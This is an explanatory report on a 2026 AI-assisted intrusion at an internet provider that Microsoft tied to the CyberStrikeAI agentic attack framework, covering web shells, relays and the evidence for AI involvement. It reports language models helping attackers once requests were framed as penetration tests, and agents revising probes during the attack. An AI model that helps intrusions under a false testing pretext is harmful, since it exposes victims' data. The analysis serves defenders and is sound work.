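# The AI-assisted break-in at an internet provider that Microsoft reported in December 2026

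## What Microsoft reported, and the terms needed to follow it

On 1 December 2026 Microsoft published *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, an account of a break-in at an internet service provider. In it, Maniath and Jasmin, writing with Microsoft's security research group, linked the intruders to CyberStrikeAI, a penetration testing platform in which AI agents plan and run security tools. The compromised machines had been communicating with a server that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, the web page operators use to direct the platform. The intruders were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and within 13 minutes they had planted remote-control scripts on three more of the provider's servers. Microsoft judged the techniques largely familiar. It concluded that AI had sped up the work, but that the evidence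 does not establish that AI ran the whole attack by itself.

The records held names, telephone numbers, addresses, account identifiers, connection locations and identifiers of the subscribers' equipment, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The episode lasted "a few hours" from the first recovered contact with the console to containment, when defenders cut the intruders off, according to a passage of Microsoft's report quoted in Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). Microsoft also described seven other intrusions that probably involved AI. Geller's *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* (2026) lists governments, retailers and railroads among the targets.

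Microsoft does not name the provider, and the news accounts do not identify its country. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft has not attributed the operation to any group it tracks. Antipov's Russian account of the case, *Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера* (2026), points out that Microsoft also does not say how many customers the theft affected.

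The date of the break-in is also missing; December is when the report came out. After the break-in, the attackers replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a different tool on the same infrastructure. The Hacker News reported on 2 December that this change had happened within the previous month, so the break-in most likely happened in November or earlier.

The public information about the intrusion comes from Microsoft, and the news accounts of the next two days are based on its report. Microsoft sells security software, and it published search queries for its Defender product with the findings. That is no reason to distrust the timings, but nobody outside the company can yet check them against a second investigation.

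### How a web application reaches a database

An internet provider keeps its customers' details in a database, a program that stores records in tables and answers queries about them. Staff and customers usually reach it through a web application, a program that runs on a server and builds pages in response to requests from a browser. This provider's web application was custom-built in PHP, a common programming language for websites, and ran on a server with Linux, an open-source operating system. The database, an Oracle product, was on another machine.

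When an employee opens a customer's page, the browser sends a request to the server, and the application works out which record the employee wants. The application then logs in to the database with its own account name and password, sends a query, and turns the result into a page. The employee never sees the database password. The application has to log in at any hour without anyone typing the password, so developers store it where the application can read it, often in a configuration file near the code.

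Anyone who can make the server run commands with the application's permissions can read whatever the application can read, including the password. Security specialists call this ability "command execution". Scrambling the stored password gives only limited protection, because the application must be able to unscramble it.

That is roughly what happened at the provider. The attackers gained the ability to run commands through the PHP application, and according to ThreatRoundup they read the database connection settings and the code that decoded the credentials. Then they used the application's own helper code to query the database. Antipov observes that the compromised system already contained a path to the data. A database that checked only the password and the machine a query came from would have accepted these queries as normal.

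It is less clear how the attackers first got command execution. Microsoft names no entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. This isn't surprising for a custom application, since the catalogue mostly covers products that many organizations use.

### Web shells, lateral movement and relays

A shell is a program into which an administrator types commands. A web shell is a script that an attacker plants on a web server to run commands remotely. The attacker sends a command in a web request, and the script runs it and returns the output in the reply. An attacker who relies only on a flaw in an application loses access when the owner repairs it, but a web shell can keep working after the repair. A firewall in front of a web server generally lets this traffic through because the server has to accept web requests.

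One way to plant such a script is to misuse an upload handler, the part of an application that receives files such as photographs or scanned forms. If the handler accepts a PHP script and saves it in a folder from which the server runs scripts, the attacker can run the script just by requesting it. The intruders at the provider found an upload handler in a neighbouring application and used it to place their web shells.

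In a separate investigation of PHP web shells on Linux servers, Microsoft found some that stayed inactive unless a request carried the right cookie, a small piece of data that browsers send to websites. In one of those attacks, a scheduled task restored the malicious file after anyone removed it. Those cases have no stated connection to the break-in at the provider, but they show why deleting a web shell may not be enough to end an intrusion.

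Lateral movement means spreading from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. A peer server is one of those other machines, reachable from the first. Moving within a network is often easier than breaking in from outside, because servers that work together tend to accept connections from one another that they would refuse from the internet. Passwords found on one machine may also work on another.

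Defenders often measure breakout time, the time from an attacker's first access to the first movement to another machine. The 13 minutes in Microsoft's report instead run from the first command that investigators recovered to the point when three peer servers had web shells. The true breakout time could be longer because, as Microsoft cautions, its timings leave out any preparation before the first observed event. It could also be shorter, because the attacker had compromised the first of those servers before the 13 minutes ended.

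A program that an attacker has planted inside a network usually needs to reach the attacker's server to fetch instructions or deliver what it has collected. It does this through an outbound connection, which starts inside the network and goes out to the internet. Attackers favour this direction because many firewalls restrict uninvited incoming traffic more tightly than outgoing traffic. A careful owner restricts outgoing traffic too, because a server full of customer records seldom has a good reason to contact an unknown address abroad.

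At the provider, some direct outbound connections failed, so the attackers used an internal relay, a compromised server that forwards traffic for others that cannot reach the internet directly. For example, suppose one server cannot connect to the internet but can reach a second server that can. The attacker installs a forwarding program on the second server, which then passes traffic between the first server and the attacker. Someone who monitors only the first server's connections sees routine traffic to another internal server.

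### Penetration testing, and why criminals use the same tools

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The owner and the tester normally agree beforehand on which systems may be attacked and when the test will happen. At the end, the tester gives the owner a list of the weaknesses found and how to fix them.

To learn anything useful for the owner, the tester has to do many of the things an attacker would do, such as looking for a way in through the web application, searching configuration files for passwords, and finding out what else can be reached from one compromised server. Software that automates this work for a tester also automates it for an attacker. The difference is whether the owner has given permission, which a program running on somebody's server can't reliably check.

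CyberStrikeAI's makers built it for authorized testing. ARTEX, the second AI-driven framework that later appeared on the attackers' infrastructure, was built for the same purpose. Decipher says attackers have increasingly turned both into weapons. ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued it in November because of such abuse. But the code had been open source, so anyone could copy it, and The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) found that independent versions were still available.

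The same difficulty applies to the language models inside these tools. Developers train many models to refuse requests for help with a crime, but a user can describe the crime as a test. The FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control and found that Chinese models were the most common, above all the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family. In a November alert that Decipher quotes, the FBI attributed their popularity partly to a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", meaning that attackers could get help by falsely claiming to have permission.

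### How an agentic offensive framework works

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls this type of software an agentic offensive framework. It lets a language model plan and carry out stages of a network attack by running tools and reading their output. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text, and cannot act on a network on its own. The framework adds a set of tools, a way to start them when the model's output calls for them, and a running record of the goal and the results so far. A model working in this way is called an agent.

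An agent works in a loop. As a harmless example, suppose an office manager asks an agent which printers in the building need toner. The model splits the goal into tasks: find the printers, get each one's toner level, and write up a list. It outputs a request for a tool that reads the office's equipment register. The framework runs the tool and returns a list of twelve printers. The model then requests a second tool that queries the printers, and ten of them respond.

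The loop is useful for the other two printers, which need steps that nobody wrote down in advance. One has not responded within the two seconds that the tool allows. The model reads the error message, raises the limit to ten seconds and tries again, and this time the printer responds. The other is on a part of the network that the manager's computer cannot reach, but the register lists a print server that can reach it, so the model sends the query through that server.

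An ordinary script would have queried the twelve printers in a fixed order and reported ten results and two errors. Decipher draws a similar contrast between CyberStrikeAI and older attack tools, which rely on actions scripted beforehand. CyberStrikeAI breaks a broad objective into a sequence of tool runs. When a run fails, it can change a setting such as a timeout and try again without waiting for the operator. It can also run several agents at once.

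The same loop works with servers instead of printers and customer records instead of toner levels. The intruders at the provider repeatedly changed an account name, a network setting or a route after seeing a result. The Hacker News relays Microsoft's interpretation that AI-enabled attacks use failures in this way to guide the next step. The intruders collected data, spread to peer servers and built the relay during overlapping periods.

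Human attackers also work in a loop. They try something, read the error message, think, and try something else. A framework shortens the pause between reading and trying, and it lets one person run many loops at once. CISA took a position consistent with this in an alert on 30 November, the day before Microsoft's report. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), the agency found that the frameworks let attackers work faster and at greater scale, so they can target more organizations and try a wider variety of paths into each, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. CISA's examples were ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI.

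The amount of work a person does in such an attack can vary widely. An operator might choose every step and use the model only to write code and read error messages, or might type in a goal and come back later for the results. An attack is AI-assisted if AI did some of the work, so both examples count. It is autonomous only if the AI chose and carried out the steps without a person directing them. Investigators on the victim's side can find it hard to tell the two apart because they see the commands that arrived, but not who or what wrote them. The console tied the break-in to CyberStrikeAI, but Microsoft says it does not show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities".

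## The intrusion at the internet provider, step by step

The commands left enough traces for Microsoft to put the main steps in order, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Microsoft gave times for only a few steps. For the rest, we know only their order or that they happened within a few hours.

| Time | Step | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the count starts | The attackers find a way to run commands through the provider's PHP application | Unknown |
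| 0 minutes | First command that Microsoft recovered; the attackers examine the server | Start of the count |
| Between 0 and about 7 minutes | They read the application's files and recover database credentials | Order of events |
| About 7 minutes | They are querying subscriber records | Microsoft's timing |
| By 13 minutes | They have placed web shells on three peer servers through an upload handler | Microsoft's timing, as an upper limit |
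| Within a few hours | They install compiled programs on peer servers and build an internal relay | Outer limit only |
| Within a few hours | Defenders contain the intrusion | Counted from the first recovered contact with the console |

### From the first command to the database

By the time of the first recovered command, the attackers could already run commands on an internet-facing Linux server with the permissions of the PHP application. They used the first commands to identify the host, the account, the kernel, the PHP restrictions and the relevant application files, according to Microsoft, as quoted by The Hacker News.

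An intruder can use these details to work out what to try next. The account determines which files the intruder can read or change. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and anyone who knows its version can look up known flaws that might give full control of the machine. PHP restrictions are settings that stop scripts from doing certain things, such as starting other programs or opening files outside a given folder. Knowing about them early saves the intruder from wasting time on methods that won't work.

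Microsoft says the intruders concentrated on "application components that handled database access rather than broad host discovery". Broad host discovery includes listing a server's users, its running programs and the machines near it, which intruders often do at this point on an unfamiliar server. Besides the connection settings and the code for decoding credentials, ThreatRoundup mentions that the attackers read the application's security settings.

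That choice probably explains much of the speed. The application could already access the records, so the intruders only had to find the files that described how it did so.

After some logins failed, the intruders tried other accounts and connection settings. The published times don't show whether they did this before or after the seven-minute mark.

### What the intruders looked up

According to The Hacker News, the intruders first read the database's configuration and schema, then counted records and took samples, and then joined details from different sets of records.

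A schema describes which tables a database has and what each column holds, but contains no customer details. A count is only a number, such as how many rows are in the customer table. A sample is a handful of actual records, enough to check that a column called "location" really holds locations.

A join combines tables that have a column in common. For example, if a provider keeps names and addresses in one table and equipment details in another, a query can match the account numbers in both and return a customer's name, address and equipment in one row. Writing a join takes more understanding of the database than copying a whole table, and the result is more useful to someone who wants to know about particular people.

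Microsoft lists six kinds of information in the subscriber records. Many shops hold four of them: names, telephone numbers, addresses and account identifiers. The other two, connection locations and the network identifiers of subscribers' equipment, are more specific to telecommunications companies, which need to know where a line connects and what device is on the end of it. "Network identifiers" could mean a modem's permanent hardware address, the internet address the provider has assigned to a household, or both.

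A website can see a visitor's internet address but normally cannot tell whose it is. Someone with the provider's records could match that address to the subscriber's name and street address, at least while the records were current. A hardware address on its own is less revealing because websites do not normally see it.

Even without internet addresses, the combination would help a fraudster. A caller who knows a customer's name, account number and router model can convincingly impersonate the provider's support staff. (That the caller would know the model is an assumption, but a hardware address often reveals the manufacturer.) A Taiwanese account of the case, 蕃新聞's *微軟示警AI輔助網攻發威 駭客7分鐘滲透電信商用戶個資* (2026), warns that criminals often use leaked provider records for fraud and targeted attacks.

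Microsoft's list doesn't include passwords, payment details or browsing histories. This is only mildly reassuring, because the list covers the subscriber records that Microsoft saw the intruders query, and the application's database account may have had access to other tables.

### Queried records and stolen records

Microsoft's analysts wrote that the operation "began querying subscriber records". Some coverage goes further, with 蕃新聞 describing the data as stolen and Decipher referring to "data exfiltration", which means moving data out of the victim's network. The passages of Microsoft's report quoted in the coverage describe the intruders querying, counting, sampling and joining records, but not copying them in bulk out of the network.

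ThreatRoundup's list of techniques covers all eight intrusions in Microsoft's report. It includes exfiltration through a webhook, a web address that accepts data automatically from other programs, but ThreatRoundup connects those uploads with the seven intrusions other than the one at the internet provider.

At least some records left the database. A database returns query results to the program that sent the query, and the intruders controlled that program. They also used the results to move from counts and samples to more specific joins, which would have been hard if no results had reached the person or AI agent choosing the next step.

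So the attackers very probably obtained at least some subscriber details, though it isn't known how many. They might have seen a few dozen sample records or copied every customer's. A cautious subscriber would assume the worse case, but because the provider is unnamed, customers can't tell whether the break-in concerns them.

### From one server to at least four

The intruders also used the application's files to spread. The Hacker News reports that they read the configurations of applications on the first server and sent test requests to the web endpoints connected with it. An endpoint is an address at which an application accepts a particular kind of request, such as looking up an invoice or storing a photograph. Applications within a company often use each other's endpoints, so their configuration files can reveal part of the network's layout. An intruder who reads them can go straight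 to services that the first server is set up to use, instead of scanning every possible address.

One of those endpoints led to the upload handler on a neighbouring application. The intruders used it to plant a web shell and reused the method elsewhere. By the 13-minute mark, they had shells on three peer servers.

Three break-ins in 13 minutes would be a lot of work if each used a different weakness, but the intruders reused one method. The hard part was finding one usable upload handler. After that, repeating the upload on another server with the same weakness could take seconds. The peer servers may well have been running the same application or copies of it, since the method worked on all of them.

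These three servers were in addition to the first, so the intruders could run commands on at least four machines by then. The final number may be higher. Microsoft says, in a summary quoted by Decipher, that the operation uploaded shells to "several" peers over the course of the intrusion.

The intruders had already reached the subscriber records without the extra servers, but these gave them another way in if the provider's staff closed the hole in the original PHP application. Servers in the same company often have different rules about what they may connect to, so the extra servers also gave the intruders a choice of positions in the network, which they soon used.

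### The executables and the relay

The intruders next installed native executables on peer servers. These are programs compiled into instructions for the processor. The operating system runs them directly, so they don't need the PHP software and aren't subject to the restrictions it places on PHP scripts.

Web shells and native programs also suit different jobs. A typical web shell stops once it has replied to a request, whereas a native program can keep running in the background, hold a connection open or pass traffic between other machines. *Microsoft Says AI Hacking Tool Breached an ISP in 13 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruders placed these programs to strengthen their foothold. That's plausible, and the programs could also have forwarded traffic for the relay.

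The attackers' outbound connections failed, most likely because the provider's network rules blocked them, although a wrong setting in the attackers' tools could have looked much the same. So the attackers found a peer server that could connect outside the network and used it as a relay.

The provider's restrictions on outgoing traffic may therefore have worked on some servers without isolating them. One server with looser rules was enough to give the others a way out, provided that they could reach it. This weakness is common in networks that have grown over the years, where administrators have opened connections for many purposes and seldom closed them.

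The intruders had been querying subscriber records through the first server before the relay appears in Microsoft's account, so the relay was not what gave them that access. It let them control the peer servers that could not call out on their own. It could also have given them a route for moving data, but whether they used it for that is unclear, as is what they took.

Microsoft says the intruders built the relay "within minutes" of the direct connections failing. That timing is measured from the failures rather than from the first recovered command, so it is not enough to place the relay within the 13 minutes.

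The defenders contained the intrusion within a few hours. By then, they may not have removed every file the intruders had left or known what the intruders had copied.

### Why the overlap matters

The data collection, the spread to peer servers and the work on the relay overlapped, although a table makes each step look finished before the next began. According to ThreatRoundup, the intruders were also building tools at the same time. They wrote, among other things, a network management client (a program for communicating with equipment such as routers) and tested it against a simulated reply.

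The intruders had to be able to run commands on the first server before they could do anything else there. They then had to read the application's files to learn how to log in to the database and which endpoints to test. After that, they could query the database and search for an upload handler in either order, because the queries required credentials but no shell on a peer server, and the search did not require subscriber records. To set up the relay, they needed control of a server that could reach the outside.

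The intruders reused the results of their internal discovery across tasks, according to The Hacker News. For example, if one task found a server's address, another could use it without repeating the search.

Because the jobs overlapped, the 13 minutes of elapsed time are a poor measure of how quickly any single job went. Three ten-minute jobs would take half an hour if one person did them in order, but only ten minutes if they ran side by side.

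Subtracting seven minutes from 13 doesn't show how long the intruders took to spread to three servers. They could have started looking for an upload handler while they were still working on the database, in which case the spreading took longer than six minutes. It could also have taken less time, if they started later and finished well before the thirteenth minute.

Because the work overlapped, the provider's staff would have faced several problems at once. Changing the database password would have closed one route to the records but left the web shells running. Deleting a shell from one peer would not have removed the shells on the others or stopped queries from the first server.

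None of this requires AI. A team of people could divide the work the same way, and one person can start a slow task in one window and carry on in another. The pattern also fits software that runs several agents at once, but that is best weighed alongside the other evidence about CyberStrikeAI.

### What the seven and 13 minutes measure

Both figures measure time from the first command that Microsoft recovered. Investigators can recover a command only if they find some trace of it, such as an entry in a log or data collected by security software. If the attackers ran earlier commands that left no surviving trace, the real intervals were longer.

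The later part of the account may also have gaps. Faisal reports that Microsoft's evidence does not establish a continuous command-and-control session, an unbroken channel through which the attackers directed the compromised machines. Investigators seem to have pieced the story together from separate traces, which is normal in such work.

The count also leaves out preparation, which could have been considerable. Attackers who target a widely used product can often start from a published flaw, but this application was custom-built, so someone may have had to find a flaw that nobody had described. That might have taken weeks. An AI agent might instead have done it in a few minutes, which would make the whole attack more impressive than the published figures suggest. There is no published evidence either way.

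Saying that the attackers broke into the provider in 13 minutes is therefore misleading, because they already controlled the application when the count began. The figure measures how far they got from there. Faisal's headline makes this mistake, although the article itself mentions the first recovered command. The title of Fadda (2026), *13 minuti per bucare un ISP* ("13 minutes to breach an ISP"), makes the same mistake. 蕃新聞 counts from the attackers' first command, without mentioning that Microsoft may not have found it.

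The seven minutes end when the intruders are querying subscriber records. They probably had not finished with the data by then, since they went on to refine their queries. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, they were both querying and joining records at about seven minutes. Microsoft wrote only that they began querying "within minutes of the first command", so the joins may have come later.

The 13-minute period ended with web shells in place on three peer servers. Fadda also places the native executables and the relay within this period, but Microsoft's quoted statements don't support that. In those statements, the 13 minutes applies only to the web shells, and the only duration given for the whole intrusion is "a few hours". Work on the relay could have started before the 13 minutes were up, since the tasks overlapped, but nobody has published when it was finished.

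The "few hours" have a different starting point, the first recovered contact with the console. That contact may have come before or after the first recovered command, so the long and short timings cannot be lined up exactly. If "a few hours" means three, 13 minutes is roughly 7 percent of the time the intruders were active. Unless the provider cut off the database early, the intruders had far longer to collect subscriber records than the headlines suggest.

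## How Microsoft tied the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, and what the evidence does not show

Microsoft based its claim that AI helped with the break-in on the connection to the CyberStrikeAI console and on the way the intruders kept adjusting their methods after failures. The console is strong evidence of which software the attackers had installed, but it shows little about how they used it, so the argument about AI's role depends mostly on those adjustments.

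### From the provider's servers to the console

The compromised servers communicated with one internet address. That address and an associated domain name served a CyberStrikeAI console, so Microsoft inferred that the operation was linked to a copy of CyberStrikeAI that the attackers controlled.

There is little reason to doubt that the traffic occurred. Microsoft's endpoint telemetry, which security software records on the machines it protects, confirms commands, processes, file operations, database queries and some network events, according to Nexo Causal's *Microsoft descreve invasão a provedor de internet com apoio de IA* (2026). Such telemetry can usually show that a program on a server opened a connection, when, and to which address.

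The purpose of the connections is less clear. They could have been requests for instructions, since ThreatRoundup says CyberStrikeAI has command-and-control functions, but Microsoft could not confirm a continuous command-and-control session. ThreatRoundup also lists a second internet address among the network traces from the provider and does not explain its role, so some of the attackers' traffic may have gone to a machine with no known connection to CyberStrikeAI.

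Investigators can also mistake two attackers for one. Microsoft's *One intrusion, two cyberattackers* (2026) describes a routine ransomware investigation that turned out to involve two attackers working in parallel. The work at the provider also ran in parallel, so the console could have belonged to one intruder and the database queries to another. That seems unlikely, because the intruders reused what they found in one task to carry out others, which two groups unaware of each other couldn't have done.

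### Whether the console was there at the time

Whoever rents a server can change what visitors see at its internet address within minutes. If Microsoft first saw the console there a month after the break-in, that would be weak evidence that it was there on the day of the break-in.

ThreatRoundup writes that the address served the console "at the time". The Hacker News uses the past tense but gives no date. Microsoft's wording gives some support to ThreatRoundup's version. In the passage quoted by Decipher, Microsoft counts the "few hours" of the intrusion from "the first recovered console contact", which only makes sense if Microsoft believed the console was already running when the provider's servers contacted the address. The phrase doesn't show how Microsoft knew this. Its analysts might have visited the address during the investigation, or looked it up in an archive of internet scans,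 which record what public servers send back to anyone who connects.

If they used an archive, the date of the scan matters. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, gives an idea of how quickly these servers come and go. The company started from one address involved in an earlier attack and found that address sending out a banner, a short text that identifies a network service, with the name CyberStrikeAI. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, the company saw 21 addresses running the platform. It last saw ten of them on or before 12 February, at least two weeks before the survey ended.

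Some of those ten servers may have kept running without Team Cymru detecting them. Even so, the list suggests that a scan would be good evidence about the break-in if it came from the same day or week, but not if it came from a month earlier or later. The attackers in this case replaced their console with a renamed copy of ARTEX within weeks.

An attacker would have had little apparent reason to fake the console, since making an ordinary server look like a hacking platform would only attract the attention of companies like Team Cymru. But it could have been fake, because anyone can copy a login page or a banner.

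### Whether a shared server could mislead

Many websites share a server, and therefore an IP address, with unrelated sites. The server typically uses the domain name in each request to decide which customer's site to show. If the attackers had only stored a file on such a server while another customer was running CyberStrikeAI there, the provider's machines would have contacted the same address without any connection to the console.

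The published details make this unlikely. A visitor who enters the bare address of a shared server normally gets a default page or an error, because the request doesn't specify which customer's site to show. Here the console appeared at both the address and the domain, so it was probably the main website on the machine. The two observations aren't independent, though, because a domain name points to an address, and both presumably led to the same console on the same server.

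A more realistic problem is that different customers may have used the same address at different times. Of the 21 addresses on Team Cymru's list, 12 belonged to the cloud companies Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and DigitalOcean. Companies like these rent out virtual servers, often by the hour, and can give a departing customer's address to the next one. An investigator who looks too late may see the new customer's website. This is another reason to want the date of Microsoft's observation.

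The attackers might also have hijacked a console that belonged to a legitimate penetration tester. Microsoft calls the console "threat actor-controlled", and the later change of software supports this but does not prove it. A tester who had lost control of a server would probably shut it down rather than let the intruders install a second attack framework on it. Records of who rented the server, when, and how they paid would be better evidence, and the hosting company might have them.

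The link between the provider's servers and an attacker-run copy of CyberStrikeAI looks solid, and the main gap is the missing date. But the link alone doesn't prove that AI did anything. ThreatRoundup lists both web-shell management and planning by agents among the platform's functions, so a person could presumably use it to track web shells and send them commands by hand, without using the agents.

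### No known group

The console also doesn't identify the people behind it, since anyone could install a copy of CyberStrikeAI without registering or buying a licence.

Microsoft has not attributed the break-in to any actor it tracks. By contrast, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published six days earlier, named six groups that had abused ARTEX: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In Microsoft's naming system, "Typhoon" stands for China and "Sleet" for North Korea, while "Storm" with a number is a provisional label for a group Microsoft has not yet fully identified. Even a provisional label means Microsoft has grouped several pieces of activity, and it has not published one for the provider's attackers.

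The evidence does not establish a link to Salt Typhoon, which US officials have blamed for break-ins at telephone and internet companies. The choice of an internet company, the interest in subscriber records, and the later installation of a version of ARTEX could suggest a connection. But a fraudster might also choose such a victim, and at least five other groups had used ARTEX by then. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft cautioned that the switch to ARTEX does not by itself link the operation to other ARTEX activity.

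Attribution usually requires more distinctive evidence than the use of a freely available tool, such as a server that a known group has used before, an unusual piece of code, or a victim that fits a long series of others. Microsoft may have too few traces of the attackers to name them, so the lack of a name doesn't mean that they were beginners, or criminals rather than spies.

### Six areas in which the intruders changed course

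Microsoft's behavioural evidence is about what the intruders did after receiving a result. The Hacker News lists six areas in which Microsoft saw the operation change course. Some of these changes would need no intelligence, because a programmer can write a list of alternatives into a script beforehand, but others would be hard to prepare for.

| Area | What changed after a result | Could a script written beforehand do this? |
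|---|---|---|
| Database access | After failed logins, the intruders tried other accounts, service names and routing settings | Yes, with a list of alternatives |
| Data collection | They went from settings and table layouts to counts and samples, and then joined details about subscribers | Only the early stages, unless its author knew the provider's tables |
| Internal discovery | They reused earlier findings and repaired a parser | The reuse, but hardly the repair |
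| Tool development | They checked which software libraries were available, revised a database probe and tested a network management client | The checks, but hardly the revisions |
| Lateral expansion | They sent test requests to connected web endpoints, found an upload handler and reused it | Partly, since vulnerability scanners do similar work |
| Communications routing | After direct connections failed, they found a peer server that could reach other destinations and relayed traffic through it | Yes, if its author expected the problem |

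The repaired parser is one of the more informative pieces of evidence. A parser is code that picks out the useful parts of a text, and the intruders' parser had trouble with capitalization, spacing, and entries that held more than one address. For example, if a configuration file lists a server as "Billing" in one place and "billing" in another, with two addresses on the same line, a simple parser might count two servers and miss an address. Repairing it means noticing that the output looks wrong, finding out why, and rewriting the code. Programmers and language models are both good at this, but a finished script can't do it unless its author has built in a way to rewrite the code.

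The most precise example is the database probe, a tool for examining Oracle listeners, the programs that receive connection requests and pass them to the right database. According to Decipher, after an attempt failed, the probe's timeout went from six to eight seconds and a packet offset moved by two bytes. An offset is a position in a block of data, counted from its beginning. If it is wrong, a program reads or writes the wrong bytes.

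The longer timeout is weak evidence of AI. Many ordinary programs wait longer after each failure, and a person would try the same thing. The corrected offset is more suggestive, because the fix takes some knowledge of how Oracle's messages are laid out. An expert might know this or look it up, but a language model could suggest the correction almost immediately.

Decipher describes agents in CyberStrikeAI as revising "packet offsets, timeouts, or encoding" before trying again, which closely matches the probe. The match supports the attribution to CyberStrikeAI if the description comes from the platform's documentation, but the reasoning is circular if Decipher based the description on this intrusion. The article doesn't make the source clear.

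Nexo Causal reports that Microsoft treated the speed of the changes as a sign of AI, particularly the quick switches between database accounts and service names after failed logins. Speed is a better clue than the changes themselves, but its strength depends on how long the intervals were. No person could have read the error, edited the code and sent a corrected probe within five seconds of the failure, but a competent programmer could have done it in four minutes. Decipher writes of "machine speed" but does not give the intervals.

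### A skilled person, a script or another AI tool

A skilled person could have carried out each step in the table, and Microsoft found the techniques largely familiar. The intruder might also have studied the application before the first recovered command, which would make reaching the subscriber records in seven minutes much less remarkable.

However, the failures are evidence against a well-rehearsed attack. Someone who had already worked out how to log in to the database would not need to try several accounts and service names, and a careful planner would not want to repair a parser and adjust a probe while the provider's staff might be watching. The intruders seem to have solved at least some of the problems as they met them. One person could do that for a single task, but several tasks were under way at once, so an explanation without AI is more plausible if the intruders were a small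 team, or one expert with a good collection of scripts.

A count of the commands would help show whether a person could have typed them. Forty commands in 13 minutes is about one every 20 seconds, which a fast typist with some prepared text could manage. Four hundred is about one every two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to type and read, although a person could start a script that runs commands at that rate.

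A conventional script would easily explain the speed and parallel work, but it would not easily explain the details specific to this provider. Its author could have prepared the use of the application's helper code and the joins between tables only after seeing the application's files and the database layout. The repaired parser and the corrected offset also suggest that a person or program revised the tools during the attack.

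An attacker might still have used a script to switch accounts after failed logins or to upload the web shells, and handled the harder problems personally. That combination is probably the strongest explanation that involves no AI. It would leave many of the same traces on the servers, and it would mean that the console was installed but the attackers used it little or only by hand.

The hardest alternative to exclude is that the attackers used a different AI tool. AI agents generally read an error and try again, and nothing in the six areas is known to be unique to CyberStrikeAI. The attackers could have written code with a separate coding assistant, or pasted error messages into an ordinary chatbot, while using the CyberStrikeAI server only to store files or receive connections. They replaced CyberStrikeAI soon afterwards, so they were evidently willing to use other tools.

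This alternative would change which software helped, but not whether AI helped. The difference matters little to a defender. It matters more to anyone judging how dangerous CyberStrikeAI is, because a break-in that depended on another program would provide little evidence about that.

The console and the behaviour support each other as evidence of AI. Many human intruders retry after a failure, so the behaviour alone would be weak evidence. But these intruders had also contacted a server with an AI attack platform on it, and the simplest explanation is that they used the platform in the attack. AI very likely did some of the work, and at least some of that AI likely ran through CyberStrikeAI.

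### Assisted or autonomous

It is harder to tell how much of the work AI did. Microsoft says the link to the console does not show how the intruders performed each action. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, Microsoft's assessment is that AI sped up the cycle of trying, failing and correcting, but that the evidence does not establish that it acted fully on its own.

The evidence fits an operator who sent every command personally, one who set a goal and let the agent choose and run the commands, or something in between. For example, the agent might have proposed each command and waited for approval, which would still count as AI-assisted.

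The division of work between people and agents could also have varied by task. An agent might have handled the failed logins alone, while a person decided that the subscriber records were worth joining. Parallel work makes this more plausible, because one person can supervise several agents without following every command. If so, a single label for the whole intrusion would leave out most of what happened.

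Some coverage describes individual steps as autonomous. The platform can work autonomously, but that doesn't prove it did so in this intrusion. The lack of proof also doesn't show that a person approved each step.

Microsoft is more confident about speed. The one-line summary of Maniath and Jasmin's report says that "AI-assisted attacks accelerated Linux server intrusions". This is a reasonable inference, but there is no record of how long the same attack on this provider would have taken without AI. AI might have saved only a few minutes for an expert with months of practice, or it might have made the attack possible for a beginner.

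### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be on the attackers' server. If the console kept a history of its tasks, investigators could read what the operator typed, which tools the agents ran, and whether anyone had to approve a step. They could then tell how closely a person directed the work, which could range from one instruction followed by hours of nearly autonomous activity to a new instruction every minute or two.

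Investigators sometimes get this kind of access. The FBI's finding about which models were popular with ARTEX users came from installations that attackers controlled. In the provider's case, replacing the console may have destroyed the history, although the hosting company could have a backup.

Prompts, the texts that a framework sends to a language model, would add detail, because they normally include the operator's goal and the results so far. Suppose a prompt contained the failed output of the database probe, the model replied with the new timeout and offset, and the revised probe appeared on the provider's server two seconds later. There would then be little doubt that the model had corrected the probe. The company that ran the model might have kept the prompts and replies, but if the attackers ran an open model on their own hardware, no outside company would have them.

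Model records could prove that a model wrote a command, but not that the framework sent it without human approval. To prove that, investigators would need the console's record of approvals, or settings showing that it didn't ask for approval.

Traffic records could strengthen the infrastructure link. NetFlow data shows which addresses communicated and when, but not what they sent. Team Cymru used it to connect a CyberStrikeAI server with devices the server had targeted in an earlier campaign. Similar data might confirm when the provider's servers contacted the console and show whether they exchanged more traffic with the second address on ThreatRoundup's list.

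Copies of CyberStrikeAI are still available, so researchers could also run it against an imitation of the provider's application and compare its commands, file names and corrections with those from the real intrusion. They would have to give the same task to other AI frameworks and to a few skilled people to test the rival explanations. If only CyberStrikeAI closely matched the intrusion, it would be much less likely that the attacker used a different AI tool.

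The easiest step would be for Microsoft to publish more of the timings it already has, showing for each failure when the result came back and when the next command arrived. Delays of a second or two, repeated through several hours of work on unfamiliar problems, would be very hard to explain without an agent. Long, irregular pauses would suggest that a person was reading the results, though a slow model can also cause pauses.

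## Seven other intrusions with similar traces

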